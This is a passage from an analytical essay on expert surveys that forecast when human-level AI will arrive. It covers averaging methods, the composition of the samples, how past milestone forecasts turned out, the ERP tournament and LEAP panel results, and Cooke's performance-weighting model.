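Most of the 26-year difference at the 50% point comes from adding the answers about FAOL. Adamczewski notes that his method gave nearly the same 50% years as the published method when he applied it to the two questions separately. He has very low confidence that the median improves on the mean, and moderate confidence in combining the questions. He argues for combining them on the grounds that one headline date will spread anyway, and that two dates let readers choose the one they like.

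But 2073 combines answers about HLMI and FAOL, so it is not a forecast of either event as the organisers described it. It also depends on how much weight each question gets, just as a date pooled from several groups of people depends on the weight given to each group. He gave the questions equal weight by resampling the answers about FAOL. If he had counted every answer once, HLMI would have had 69% of the weight, because more people received that question, and the date would have been earlier. His advice to publish two points of the forecast, such as the 20% and 80% years, is easier to accept, since it shows how uncertain the respondents were however an analyst combines their answers.

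### How averaging and the mix of people interact

The averaging rule also determines how much the choice of sample matters. Suppose the respondents belong to two camps. In the early camp, everyone thinks the chance that HLMI has still not arrived halves every 10 years, and in the late camp everyone thinks it halves every 50 years. These are exponential curves, a special case of the gamma, with medians of 10 and 50 years. If the early camp's share of the sample is $w$, the averaged curve reaches 50% at the $t$ for which

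$$w\,2^{-t/10}+(1-w)\,2^{-t/50}=\frac{1}{2}$$

If the sample is split evenly between the two camps, the average forecast reaches 50% in about 20 years, well before the midpoint of 30. By then the early camp gives HLMI a 75% chance of having arrived and the late camp gives it 24%, which average to about 50%. The 50% point is about 14 years away if three quarters of the sample are in the early camp, and about 33 years away if one quarter are.

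The next table repeats the calculation for camps that are closer together.

| Medians of the two camps | Three quarters early | Half and half | One quarter early |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 50 years | 14 | 20 | 33 |
| 17 and 34 years | 20 | 24 | 28 |
| 20 and 30 years | 22 | 24 | 27 |

Moving half the sample from one camp to the other changes the forecast date by 19 years when the camps are 40 years apart, and by 5 years when they are 10 years apart.

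The median of individual medians, by contrast, depends on which camp has the majority. If everyone in the early camp gives a median of 10 years and everyone in the late camp gives 50, reducing the early camp's share from 90% to 60% leaves the result at 10 years, but reducing it from 51% to 49% moves the result to 50 years.

The middle row uses the 2023 forecasts from the two question forms, treating each half of the respondents as a camp. The even mix gives 24 years, which matches the published forecast. If the organisers had surveyed the same respondents but given the fixed-probabilities form to three quarters of them instead of half, the published date would have been about 2043. If they had given it to one quarter, the date would have been about 2051.

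Real respondents rarely form two distinct camps, and Adamczewski found no strong split in the answers about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). But when he plotted the probabilities that individuals gave for full automation of labor (FAOL) by 2080 and by 2100, there was one large cluster near 0% and another near 100%. Small changes in who answers, or in how an analyst averages the answers, can therefore move the FAOL date much more than the HLMI date.

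### The effects side by side

The table lists the gaps from smallest to largest. A gap between two groups of people would shift a survey's date by its full size only if the organisers replaced one group entirely with the other. But they can easily give everyone the same question form, and doing so in 2023 would have made the published date seven years earlier or ten years later, depending on which form they chose.

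| What differs | Gap in years | Basis of the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Venue, 2023 (two original or four added) | 0.25 | Groups of respondents |
| Averaging rule, 2023 (mean of curves or median answer) | 3 to 6 | Same answers, different calculation |
| Group, 2012–13 (earliest and latest median) | 10 | Groups of respondents |
| Region of first degree, 2023 (Asia or elsewhere) | 11 | Groups of respondents |
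| Year of survey (2022 or 2023) | 13 | Different samples, same question |
| Question type, 2023 (naming years or giving probabilities) | 17 | Random assignment |
| Region of first degree, 2016 (Asia or North America) | 44 | Groups of respondents |
| Event, 2023 (HLMI or FAOL) | 69 | Random assignment, but several differences between the questions |

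## Whether AI researchers are good forecasters of AI

Knowing how to build AI systems doesn't necessarily make someone good at predicting how fast they will improve. A survey that got an answer from every AI researcher, and weighted the answers in a way nobody disputed, would accurately show what AI researchers believe about HLMI but could still be a poor forecast.

Grace and colleagues accept that experts often forecast badly in their own subjects, and they cite the psychologist Philip Tetlock and a 2021 paper by Savage and colleagues. Tetlock collected predictions from political experts for about two decades and found that simple rules, such as assuming that current trends will continue, often did better than the experts. The paper by Savage and colleagues concerns technology forecasts, where the true value too often falls outside the range that experts gave.

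In the author surveys, respondents disagree so widely that most of them must be far from the truth, and their answers change a great deal with the wording of the questions. The group's average can still be more accurate than its members' forecasts, because averaging cancels errors in opposite directions, but it doesn't remove errors that everyone shares. Finding out which kind of error dominates requires comparing old forecasts with what happened.

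### How the milestones turned out

In 2016 the organisers of the first author survey also asked when AI would manage 32 narrower tasks, from folding laundry to writing a bestselling novel. A task counted as feasible once one of the best-funded laboratories could get AI to do it within a year. Levermore (2023) graded the answers six and a half years later. Because a laboratory might need a year to achieve a feasible task, he compared what AI could do in February 2023 with what researchers had expected to be feasible within five and a half years of the survey. He judged that AI had met 10 of the 32 milestones, while the researchers' median answers implied about nine.

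He also calculated a Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the probability $p_i$ given to each event and the outcome $o_i$ (1 if it happened, 0 if it didn't):

$$\text{Brier score}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i-o_i)^2$$

Lower Brier scores are better, and a person who says 50% every time scores 0.25. The researchers' medians scored 0.21. They were about right on the overall pace, since their score would have been worse if they had expected every task to take 1.5 times as long (0.27) or to happen 1.5 times sooner (0.29).

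They did much less well on which tasks would come first. Someone who gave all 32 tasks the same 28% chance (nine in 32) would have scored 0.22, almost as good as the researchers. Levermore is kinder to them, because the score worsened to 0.31 when he shuffled their forecasts randomly among the tasks. But he reports only one shuffle, and a shuffle is easy to beat, since it attaches confident forecasts to the wrong tasks. The medians put seven tasks at somewhere between 50% and 89%, and AI had met only three of those. It had not folded laundry as well as people or beaten the best players of the video game *Angry Birds*. Six of the ten successes, including writing simple Python code and transcribing speech, were tasks that the medians had given less than an even chance. (Levermore rounded most probabilities down, which makes the researchers look slightly worse than they were.)

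The grades are partly a matter of taste. Levermore marked a good high-school history essay as not yet met, but in a discussion of *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 expert survey on progress in AI*, a copy of his analysis, he thought that GPT-4 met the standard. Scott Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, counted the essay as met in 2023, exactly the year of the median forecast. He found that AI had reached six milestones earlier than forecast and six later, or was already overdue on them. (His table seems to show eight late ones if delays of a year or less count.)

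A new set of authors answered the same questions in the summer of 2022, and their forecasts were far less accurate. Alexander counted nine milestones that AI met earlier than the median forecast and none that it met later. A program called Pluribus had beaten top professionals at poker in 2019, yet the median respondent in 2022 expected that AI would not play well enough to win the World Series of Poker until 2027. Respondents may have been confused to see an old achievement on the list and assumed that the organisers meant something harder. That doesn't explain why the median forecasts were between four and ten years for the five milestones that ChatGPT met about three months after the survey closed.

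"Nine to none" overstates the failure, though. Alexander was writing in 2023, and the earliest median date in the 2022 survey was 2024, so no milestone could have counted as late yet. A fairer test uses the dates by which respondents gave each milestone a 10% chance of being met. If their forecasts were well calibrated, AI would meet about three of the 32 milestones before those dates. By Alexander's count, it had already met eight. This is still a bad result, although the eight are not independent, because a single product accounts for many of them.

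Researchers who published at the same two conferences probably did not become so much worse at forecasting in six years. Alexander suggests that many respondents had no real model of progress and chose a wait that sounded reasonable, perhaps five or ten years for something hard but not impossible. For a milestone reached in 2022, a guess of "six years" would look prescient if made in 2016 and foolish if made in 2022. In his figures, the median milestone's predicted date moved three years later between the two surveys, half the shift expected if respondents had kept the same wait. Grace and colleagues also found that predicted dates for 15 of the 18 tasks they compared moved later after 2016. If Alexander is right, the good score for 2016 was partly luck.

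The HLMI forecasts don't fit this pattern. According to Portfolio, the predicted wait for HLMI shrank from 45 years in the 2016 survey to 18 years at the end of 2024, so respondents weren't repeating the same number. But the predicted date moved from 2060 to 2042 in about two and a half years, so whenever HLMI arrives, at least one of those dates will be wrong by nine years or more.

It is too early to grade the 2023 survey's forecasts properly. Respondents gave 33 of 39 tasks at least a 50% chance of being feasible within ten years, and many of the predicted dates are still in the future. Grading the forecasts now would count the milestones that AI met early but few that it missed, which would make the respondents look more cautious than they were.

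### Experts and superforecasters in one tournament

The author surveys can't show whether other people would have forecast better, since only authors answered. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a 2022 tournament in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts made forecasts over four months about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Participants were rewarded for accuracy and for giving reasons that improved other people's forecasts.

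By 2025 the answers to 38 of the 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to what AI actually achieved.

| What AI achieved | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
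| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

AI experts and superforecasters both expected less progress than there was, but the experts assigned about two and a half times as much probability to the actual outcomes. On these questions, a survey that replaced AI experts with superforecasters would have been less accurate.

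The climate questions make it harder to conclude that experts know their own field better. Superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 per kilogram, and the experts' was $3.50. The actual price was $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air, and experts expected 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. In both fields the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did. That made them more accurate about AI, which moved fast, and less accurate about climate technology, which moved slowly. The experts could have done better on AI because they knew more or because experts are generally hopeful about their own field, and we can't tell which from four closely related questions.

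Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering in their own field were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a gap that chance could easily produce. A sample of educated members of the public did far worse, at 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. Choosing people for their expertise therefore helped about as much as choosing them for their forecasting record.

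Neither group's individual forecasters beat a formula that assumed no change or one that extended the current trend. The institute attributes this partly to the many questions about unlikely events that didn't happen. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which may have been enough to beat the no-change formula but not the trend. This supports pooling forecasts, but it also suggests that simply extending a trend can rival them on short-range questions. Forecasters can't do the same for HLMI because it has no agreed measure to extend.

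### A standing panel of experts

The institute has since set up the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which answers new questions every month. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that the organisers looked for the experts whom policymakers would be most inclined to consult. This is a different criterion for expertise from having published a paper. It also selects for influence, and policymakers may choose whom to consult by prominence rather than accuracy.

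The organisers drew on four communities:

| Group | How the organisers found people | On the full list | Took part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer scientists | Most-cited AI authors, stratified by age, and authors of the top-rated papers at leading conferences | 719 | 61 |
| Economists | Most-cited authors on AI and technology, a standing panel of US economists, and attendees of economics conferences on AI | 773 | 66 |
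| Industry staff | Contributors to frontier models and employees of AI companies that have raised a lot of money | 1,640 | 57 |
| Policy researchers | Research staff at institutions prominent in debates on AI policy | 881 | 96 |

They also invited people from *TIME* magazine's lists of the most influential people in AI and let invitees recommend others, which led to another 172 invitations. A recommended person who didn't fit one of the four groups needed more than 1,000 citations, or more than 300 for a doctoral student or recent graduate. The panel had 339 experts when the first results came out, and the 59 missing from the table were presumably invited in these ways.

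LEAP includes economists and the staff of AI companies, whom the author surveys mostly miss. But the industry group had the lowest take-up, with only 3.5% of those on the full list taking part, compared with 7% across all four groups. The overall rate is less than half that of the 2023 author survey, though LEAP takes much more time. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each monthly questionnaire, and the median superforecaster spent 90. Murphy and colleagues reweighted the answers to match the people on their original lists, and say that this left their main conclusions unchanged.

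LEAP also pays people partly for accuracy, using scoring rules under which forecasters do best by stating what they believe. The organisers publish in advance how they will decide each answer. The author surveys do neither, and their respondents receive the same reward whatever they write.

Murphy and colleagues found that computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers mostly agree, which is the most important result for the argument about who counts as an expert. The differences between the four groups were small, and few were statistically significant. The comparison sorted people by their current jobs into groups of 68 to 119, so it could miss a moderate difference on any one question. But if economists were systematically doubtful about AI and company staff systematically enthusiastic, the difference should have shown up across many questions. The experts disagree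 mainly within the groups. A quarter of them gave AI a chance above 81% of solving, or substantially helping to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems (famous unsolved problems in mathematics) by 2040, while another quarter gave it a chance below 30%.

Experts and superforecasters also gave similar answers. Where the two groups differed in the panel's first three rounds, experts expected slightly more progress. By spring 2026 some of these differences had reversed, and superforecasters gave earlier dates for AGI and for long software tasks.

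### The AGI dates of 2050 and 2047

In April and May 2026 the organisers asked the panel when AGI would arrive. They defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and costs no more than five times as much as human labour. The median expert forecast was 2050 and the median superforecaster forecast was 2047, according to the Forecasting Research Institute.

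These dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median member of each group gave an 80% chance, so they are not 50% years in the sense used so far. The unconditional probability is 0.8 times the conditional one, so it reaches 50% when the conditional probability reaches 62.5%. Experts put the conditional probability at 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, and a straight line between those points reaches 62.5% in 2057 or 2058. This is approximate, because it combines medians of separate answers, but ignoring the condition makes the experts' date about seven years too early.

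That is about fifteen years later than the 2042 from the most recent author survey, although the panel's event looks easier because it excludes physical work and allows the machine to cost more than a person. The panel also answered more than a year after that survey, when AI had progressed much further. Either LEAP's experts are more cautious than the machine-learning authors, or the question's wording again affected the answers, since LEAP's organisers asked for the year in which more than half of the panelists would *agree* that AGI exists.

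Somebody has to decide whether AGI has arrived before the forecasts can be scored, and a vote of the panel is at least a clear rule. (The 2022 tournament had a similar question, on whether Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and experts 9%.) But people may keep arguing about the definition for years after a system meets it, and a respondent who expects this should give a later date.

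In an earlier LEAP question, the organisers described slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030 and asked what share of the panel would say, in 2030, that each description was closest to reality. They then reported that the average expert saw "a 23% chance" of the rapid scenario. Critics pointed out that a share of votes is not a probability. Two panelists could both correctly answer 23% while disagreeing about how likely rapid progress is. One is sure that progress will be moderate, but thinks 23% of the panel will call it rapid anyway. The other sees a 23% chance of progress so rapid that everybody will agree, and otherwise expects no votes for it.

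The institute accepted the criticism and corrected its wording to say that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will say the world is closest to the rapid scenario. That is accurate, but we learn much less from it about what the experts expect to happen. The AGI question doesn't have quite the same fault, since a majority either will or won't agree by a given year, and a person can give that event a probability.

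### The panel's record so far

LEAP has existed only since June 2025, and its first results again show experts underestimating AI progress. In late 2025 the median expert predicted that the best AI system's score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of programming problems, would reach 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

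A reader's comment on that article shows how few problems the jump involved. The section had 15 problems, so 33% is five and 14% is about two. The best earlier models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three. GPT-5.2 therefore added two to the number of problems that AI systems had collectively solved. The experts' forecast was still too low, because the question will resolve at 33% or more, but a difference of three problems is little evidence of anyone's forecasting skill.

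The panel's forecasts for METR's time-horizon measure show a similar pattern. METR, which tests AI systems, estimates the longest software tasks a model can complete at a given success rate, measured by the time a human expert would need. At an 80% success rate, the best model's time horizon was 1.5 hours when LEAP's spring 2026 survey opened. Experts expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, superforecasters 3.5 and the public 3. Before the survey closed, with more than seven months left in the year, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model.

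### People who expect HLMI soon

If underestimates are so common, the people who expect HLMI earliest may be the best forecasters. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, tested a similar idea by analysing a survey in which 421 people predicted what would happen in AI during 2025. Most had found the survey through the social-media posts and newsletter of a group called AI Digest. They were fairly junior, and half expected HLMI by 2030.

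Their median forecasts for benchmarks were good:

| Benchmark | Level when people answered | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; 1 is a human baseline) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software faults) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (security competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

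(Some people answered after OpenAI had announced its o3 model, which raised the starting level to about 72% on SWE-bench Verified and 24% on FrontierMath.)

The forecasters were worse at predicting AI's effects outside the laboratory. They expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion, but it reached $30.4 billion. They expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6% did. This weakness matters for HLMI forecasts because the definition of HLMI includes cost, and a person can predict test scores well without knowing much about when machines will do a job more cheaply than people.

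Epoch AI then grouped the forecasters by when they expected HLMI. On the benchmark questions, where higher scores are better, those who expected it by 2030 averaged −0.014 and those who expected it later averaged +0.059. That gap is tiny compared with the range of individual scores, about −6 to 2, and chance alone would produce one at least as large about 39% of the time. The early group tended to forecast higher AI performance on the benchmarks, but this had little effect on its overall score.

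This is weaker evidence of equality than it seems, because 90% of the respondents expected HLMI by 2040. Most of the "later" group therefore expected it in the 2030s, and few respondents, if any, expected it as late as 2080. A person can also expect fast progress on benchmarks but a late date for HLMI, if they think benchmarks leave out most of what makes a job hard. Forecasts for 2025 can't show whether that view is right.

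### Weighting people by their record

If some people forecast better than others, a survey organiser could give their answers more weight. This is called performance weighting, and it relies on people's past accuracy instead of a definition of expertise. The forecasting website Metaculus does a version of this, giving more weight to users whose past predictions were better. Alexander cites an analysis in which Metaculus beat a simple statistical formula by 1.25 points on 1,373 yes-or-no questions, and by 0.88 on the 56 that were about AI. He describes the improvement on AI questions as about half as big, though it is closer to 70% as big. Despite its good general record, Metaculus has not produced a stable date for general AI. Grace and colleagues note that its median year was 2039 in 2023 and 2031 in 2025.

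The best-known formal method is the "classical model" of Roger Cooke, a mathematician who works on risk analysis. The analyst asks each expert a set of test questions whose answers the analyst knows or soon will. For each question, the expert gives three values that the expert thinks the truth has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. These values divide the possible answers into four bands, which should contain the truth 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time.

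The *calibration score* measures how well the expert's record matches those percentages. If a share $s_b$ of the $N$ true answers fell in band $b$, and the share should have been $p_b$, the score is

$$C=P\left(\chi^2_3\ \ge\ 2N\sum_{b}s_b\ln\frac{s_b}{p_b}\right)$$

This is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated person would, by chance, have a record at least this far from the ideal. Scores range from close to 0 for a very poor record to 1 for a perfect one.

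An expert could be well calibrated by giving enormous ranges, so Cooke adds an *information score* that rewards narrow ones. If band $b$ covers a share $r_b$ of all the values that the analyst considers plausible, the score for one question is

$$I=\sum_{b}p_b\ln\frac{p_b}{r_b}$$

and the analyst averages it over the questions. The expert's weight is then proportional to $C\times I$, or zero if $C$ is below a cut-off. Analysts often set the cut-off at whatever level gives the combined forecast the best score on the test questions.

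Suppose three researchers answer 20 test questions with ranges and also give the chance of HLMI by 2050. For simplicity, assume that each person's ranges are in the middle of the plausible values and always cover the same share of them.

| | Researcher A | Researcher B | Researcher C |
|---|---|---|---|
| True answers in each of the four bands | 1, 9, 9, 1 | 2, 8, 7, 3 | 5, 5, 5, 5 |
| Calibration score | 1.00 | 0.27 | 0.0001 |
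| Share of plausible values inside the 5%–95% range | one half | one fifth | one tenth |
| Information score | 0.37 | 1.15 | 1.76 |
| Weight, with a cut-off of 0.05 | 55% | 45% | 0% |
| Chance of HLMI by 2050 | 30% | 60% | 95% |

With equal weights, the three forecasts average 62%. With Cooke's weights, the average is 0.55 × 30% + 0.45 × 60%, or about 44%. Researcher C's confident forecast gets no weight because C's ranges contained only 10 of the 20 answers, when they should have contained 18. Researcher B is less well calibrated than A but gets nearly as much weight because B's ranges were much narrower and still contained 15 answers.

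This method wouldn't work on the published author surveys because they don't have a suitable set of test questions for each respondent. LEAP suits it much better, since the same people answer month after month, they give ranges, and many questions resolve within a year or two. Its organisers plan to identify the most accurate panelists and look at their long-run forecasts.

The choice of test questions would be contentious, though. In the 2022 tournament, the questions on AI benchmarks would have favoured experts, while the two on climate technology would have favoured superforecasters. An analyst studying HLMI would naturally use questions about AI, but their outcomes tend to be correlated, since one strong model can beat the forecasts on several benchmarks in the same week. Twenty such questions may contain no more information than four or five independent ones, yet Cooke's formula treats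 all twenty as independent. A researcher who is always optimistic would get a high weight after a year of fast progress and a low one after a slow year.

Weighting forecasts by track record would also make little difference if the leading groups are equally accurate. Experts and superforecasters in the tournament were so close in overall accuracy that their records would justify nearly equal weights. LEAP's two conditional medians for AGI are only three years apart, so changing their weights could move the combined date by at most three years. Weighting individuals could move it further, because individuals disagree far more than the groups do.

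The most serious obstacle is that test questions resolve soon, while HLMI may be decades away. Nobody has shown that people who predict next year's benchmark scores well can also predict an event in 2050 well. Levermore looked for evidence on this and found none either way. The two could require quite different skills, because a one-year forecast mostly depends on knowing the current trend, while an HLMI forecast depends on knowing when that trend will change and which tasks will take longest to automate.

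The tournament offers an indirect check, using forecasts of risk rather than dates. Grace and colleagues report that its superforecasters gave a median 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while its AI experts gave 3%. The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of long-term risks. The more accurate forecasters therefore did not lean towards either view, and weighting participants by their short-range scores would not have narrowed the disagreement. More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030, which will show whether accuracy over three years predicts accuracy over eight.
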